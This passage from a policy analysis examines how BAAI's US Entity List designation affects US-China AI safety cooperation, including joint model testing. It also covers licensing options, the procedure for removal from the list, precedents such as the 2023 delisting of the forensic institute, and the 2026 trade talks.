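BAAI could help write these definitions at almost no risk to American security. But CAICT or Tsinghua could do the same, so the listing does little harm to safety cooperation here.

Joint testing is much harder. A good set of biological test questions shows which problems an attacker would have to solve, and a cyber test may rely on flaws that no one has fixed. Even the results can be dangerous, because announcing that a certain open model gives good advice on growing a pathogen would show attackers which model to download.

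The partners could reduce the risk by testing separately and sharing only whether the model passed. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with secure systems that let people run a test without seeing its contents. But knowing only that the model failed would give BAAI's engineers little help in fixing it, and they would soon ask for the details.

Here BAAI is hard to replace, because it decides what goes into its own models and when to release them. The listing therefore does the most harm to cooperation in the small area where sharing is most dangerous. The US government doesn't seem to consider the whole subject off limits. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials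 can control what they disclose in such talks more easily than BIS can supervise a university laboratory.

### Narrower designs

BIS could make room for safety work without letting BAAI buy chips. It has at least three ways to do this, some riskier than others.

Official guidance would have the smallest downside. BIS could publish examples of what researchers may do with a listed institute, such as speaking at an open workshop or helping to draft a statement on red lines. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing guidance for academics mostly covers checking partners' identities and possible military links, with little on particular technologies. New guidance wouldn't legalise anything new, but more people would use the freedom they already have, and a few might reveal too much in conversation or attract the interest of Chinese intelligence. Guest and Williams left espionage out of their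 analysis and said they would welcome work on it, so the size of that risk is uncertain.

BIS could also review applications for safety work case by case while keeping its presumption of denial for everything else. A team that wanted to send BAAI a private test would describe the test, the recipients and what they would learn. Officials could let the team warn BAAI about a dangerous flaw but not share the prompts that exposed it. The security risks would be that officials make mistakes and that BAAI passes on what it receives. BIS would need reviewers who understand both AI and biology, and a small research group might still decide that applying wasn't worth the effort. BIS could help other applicants by publishing short, anonymous summaries of its decisions.

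A licence exception for safety work would be faster, because researchers could send material without asking first. Speed would matter if a team found a serious flaw in a model that BAAI was about to release. But this design poses the greatest security risk, since researchers would decide for themselves what counted as safety work, a term that can be stretched to cover reinforcement learning from human feedback. BIS could limit the exception to verification, incident reporting and urgent warnings about BAAI's own models, and require a report after each use. BIS could then detect abuse, but only after the material had reached Beijing.

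## How could the academy come off the list?

BAAI can petition for removal, or one of the US departments on the End-User Review Committee can propose it. Either route requires a unanimous committee vote, although a majority was enough to add BAAI. It isn't publicly known whether BAAI has filed a petition, and there is no sign that its entry had changed by December 2026.

### The procedure

BIS (2008) added the right to request removal to the regulations when it widened the grounds for listing foreign organisations. A listed organisation writes to the committee's chair at the Commerce Department and gives its reasons in English, as BIS requires. The chair sends the request to the other departments.

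The departments have 30 days to vote after the chair circulates a request, unless they all agree to wait, according to CustomsMobile's text of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The text sets no deadline for circulating the request, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

One department can block a removal, but any department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The committee and the board can decide by majority. So if the State Department wanted BAAI removed to help talks on AI and the Pentagon refused, State could take the case to a level where the Pentagon has no veto.

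BIS's written reply to a petition for removal from the list is final, and the regulations do not let BAAI appeal it through the usual export-control procedure.

According to BIS, the committee also reviews the whole list every year and considers whether the reasons for each listing still apply. It has presumably reviewed BAAI's entry at least once since March 2025.

BAAI could ask the committee to modify its entry rather than remove it, for instance by dropping the footnote 4 designation or by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for safety work. Like removal, a modification needs a unanimous vote. BIS can approve a single licence without changing the entry, so a licence for one joint safety test would be the easiest concession to arrange.

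### Answering evidence that nobody has published

BAAI knows the accusation but, as far as the public record shows, not the evidence. Under the published procedure, the committee doesn't have to show a petitioner its file. BIS must state the decision in its reply but doesn't have to give reasons, so BAAI could be refused without learning what it had failed to prove.

The legal test makes removal harder because the committee needs only reasonable cause. Even if BAAI showed that it had no current military customer, the committee could keep it on the list because of an old project or a future risk.

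A serious petition would probably have to cover at least these points:

- what American chips and software BAAI bought, and which projects used them
- its contracts with state-owned partners such as China Telecom
- any defence work that its part-time scholars did with its equipment
- who owns Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, the company next door, and which of the two developed chips

BAAI could also promise to refuse military contracts and let outsiders check how it uses American equipment. But it depends on Beijing's city government and would probably need official permission to show its contracts to US officials. Some American officials would doubt the documents anyway, because they would not include any secret contracts.

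### Has BAAI petitioned?

Export Compliance Daily reported that BAAI publicly asked to be removed from the list, but the request was only a press statement, and the parts the press quoted contain no evidence that the committee could have checked. Neither BAAI nor BIS appears to have announced a formal petition since. Their silence is only weak evidence that BAAI never filed one, since BIS answers petitioners by letter and a refusal does not change the published list.

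BAAI appears to have still been on the Entity List in mid-2026. BIS removed only one entity in 2025, an unrelated company, and none in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). No later change to BAAI's entry appears to have been reported.

Removals are currently rare. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 organisations that BIS added to the list between March and October 2025. Nobody outside the government knows how many listed organisations petitioned for removal, so this count doesn't give a success rate. The firm also found that BIS had lost many staff and was processing licence applications more slowly, which might delay petitions too.

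### The police institute and fentanyl

The closest precedent for removing a listing in exchange for cooperation involves the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security. The Commerce Department listed it in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. BIS removed it on 16 November 2023, the day after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to resume work against drug trafficking.

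In *Entity List Removal* (2023), BIS explained the removal only by citing a "removal proposal" and a review. Under the regulations, departments propose removals and listed organisations request them, so a US department probably started the process.

Other officials were more open about the bargain. State Department spokesperson Matt Miller called the Chinese institute's listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on the chemicals used to make fentanyl (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). China's Foreign Ministry had complained that the listing seriously hindered China's fentanyl monitoring system, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2023).

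Two Commerce officials later defended the decision before a House subcommittee. Matthew Axelrod testified that China had taken "concrete actions" and that some companies had stopped operating, but that it was too early for measurable results. Thea Rozman Kendler said the departments had weighed human rights as well as fentanyl, and that they decide on removals unanimously. Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, called the deal a "dangerous precedent". He asked whether the United States would also take Huawei off the list if China offered help on climate change, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*.

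Mills's objection applies to BAAI. If a government can get its institutes delisted by withholding cooperation on a shared danger, it has a reason to withhold more. Supporters of the 2023 deal could answer that fentanyl was killing many Americans, and that this mattered more than the delisted institute's access to American goods.

That answer would be harder to give for BAAI. AI safety talks aim to prevent harm that is mostly in the future, so politicians feel less pressure to make an unpopular concession. BIS also accused BAAI of defence work, so officials would have to decide that the accusation had been wrong or no longer mattered, which they didn't have to do to remove the police institute. The Pentagon would also have to vote for removal or be overruled.

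The third reason is bargaining power. China was unwilling to cooperate on fentanyl while the institute was listed, and only the Chinese government could act against the chemical makers. But China has not publicly made BAAI's removal a condition of talks on AI. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026 with no sign that BAAI had come off the list, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua can supply experts in BAAI's place.

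The politics have also become less favourable. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, joined colleagues in asking for the police institute's immediate return to the list (Senator Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*). Human rights advocates, including the Uyghur lawyer Rayhan Asat, also objected to the removal, so such a deal could also draw criticism from people who do not oppose cooperation with China.

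### The removal during the 2025 truce

BIS removed only one company from the list in 2025, Arrow China Electronics Trading, a subsidiary of the American company Arrow Electronics. The removal took effect on 10 November, about a month after BIS had added the company. BIS also deleted six aliases from the entry for a Hong Kong company with a similar name, which stayed on the list. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) describes the Hong Kong company as unrelated to the American group.

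BIS's explanation in *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) suggests that the removal was an ordinary correction rather than a concession to China, although it came on the same day that BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule after trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. BIS had received new information about how the names in the two entries were related, along with promises of better export compliance, and it concluded that the companies removed did not pose a significant risk. Chinese negotiators would also have had little reason to seek the removal of an American company's subsidiary.

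Arrow's case shows that a listed organisation can come off the list quickly when it has facts that the committee lacked. BAAI may have such facts about its neighbour, Wisdom Technology. If it could prove that Wisdom Technology was a separate company and had made the chips, it would have answered half of BIS's accusation, but it would still have to answer the half about AI models. BAAI also lacks an American parent company that BIS can hold to its promises.

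### The requests in Shanghai

Alvin Graylin ranked the requests he heard from Chinese participants at the World AI Conference in July 2026 by frequency and intensity. Removing firms from sanctions, export-control and risk lists came first, ahead of access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. His contacts described delisting as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic for Beijing.

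Graylin names Alibaba and Tencent as companies lobbying against their designations. He says Huawei did not join them because it has accepted its listing as permanent. He doesn't mention BAAI, but his account rests on conversations at one event in Shanghai, where companies with large foreign businesses had the most reason to raise the subject. BAAI may therefore have supporters he didn't meet.

The two named companies' best-known complaints are also about a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon could remove Alibaba from that list without the End-User Review Committee discussing BAAI.

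Graylin favours a "conditional pilot delisting" of a few non-sensitive firms. He argues that this would be reversible and easy to verify, and would give the United States a new way to check Chinese behaviour. Sceptics, he writes, object that delisting "transfers real capability in exchange for goodwill" while Beijing gives up little. He agrees with them about China's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences.

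**The law partly supports his claim that removal is reversible.** The committee can put an organisation back on the list by majority vote, which is easier than taking it off. But it can't recall chips, software or know-how that BAAI acquires in the meantime, and a few months would be enough to buy a cluster that lasts for years. Once off the list, BAAI would still need a licence for the most advanced chips, like any company based in China, but it would no longer be excluded from the eased policy of January 2026.

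Verification is the weaker part of the argument as it applies to BAAI. US officials could visit BAAI and count the servers it received. They would find it much harder to tell whether a model trained on those servers went to a military laboratory, which is the kind of use BIS listed BAAI over. Graylin's proposal covers non-sensitive firms, so an institute accused of developing AI for defence is a poor first candidate unless the evidence against it turns out to be thin.

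A trial for BAAI would therefore make more sense if it excluded chips. The committee could keep the licence requirement for hardware and lift it for test software and safety methods, in return for a full account of BAAI's defence links. Foreign safety researchers could then work with BAAI more easily, while BAAI would gain little computing power. The Chinese government might value this less than full removal, since much of the appeal of delisting is symbolic.

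Graylin himself doubts that the United States has the political support to sustain such a deal. He suggested watching for removals from the Entity List as the clearest sign that Washington was open to the idea.

### Listings in the 2026 trade talks

So far the US government has made its concessions by holding back new listings. In June 2026 it emerged that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration delayed the additions to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

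BAAI's position therefore looks partly like bad timing. BIS listed it in March 2025, before the truce. If the committee had approved the same entry a year later, the administration might well have left it unpublished. Delaying a listing is also politically easier than reversing one, because no official has to explain why a published accusation no longer matters.

Trump and Xi had held two summits in 2026 by the end of September. After the first, in Beijing in May, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

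The second meeting, in Washington on 24 September, launched the AI dialogue but left technology competition unresolved, according to *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026). *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) describes the trade concessions as minor.

*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments extended their trade truce by only two months and left technology restrictions for the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have announced the removal of any Chinese organisation from the Entity List.

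In November both governments extended temporary suspensions by two months. BIS kept the Affiliates Rule on hold. China kept suspending its export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and its measures against 11 on a separate "unreliable entity list", according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

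Even under China's suspensions, Chinese exporters must apply before sending the 16 organisations dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses), and the commerce ministry approves applications that meet its requirements. The American equivalent would be to keep BAAI on the list but drop the presumption of denial for a few months. Negotiators could offer that in the next round without saying that BIS was wrong about BAAI. The committee would still have to approve the change, and Beijing would have to want it more than relief for its large companies.
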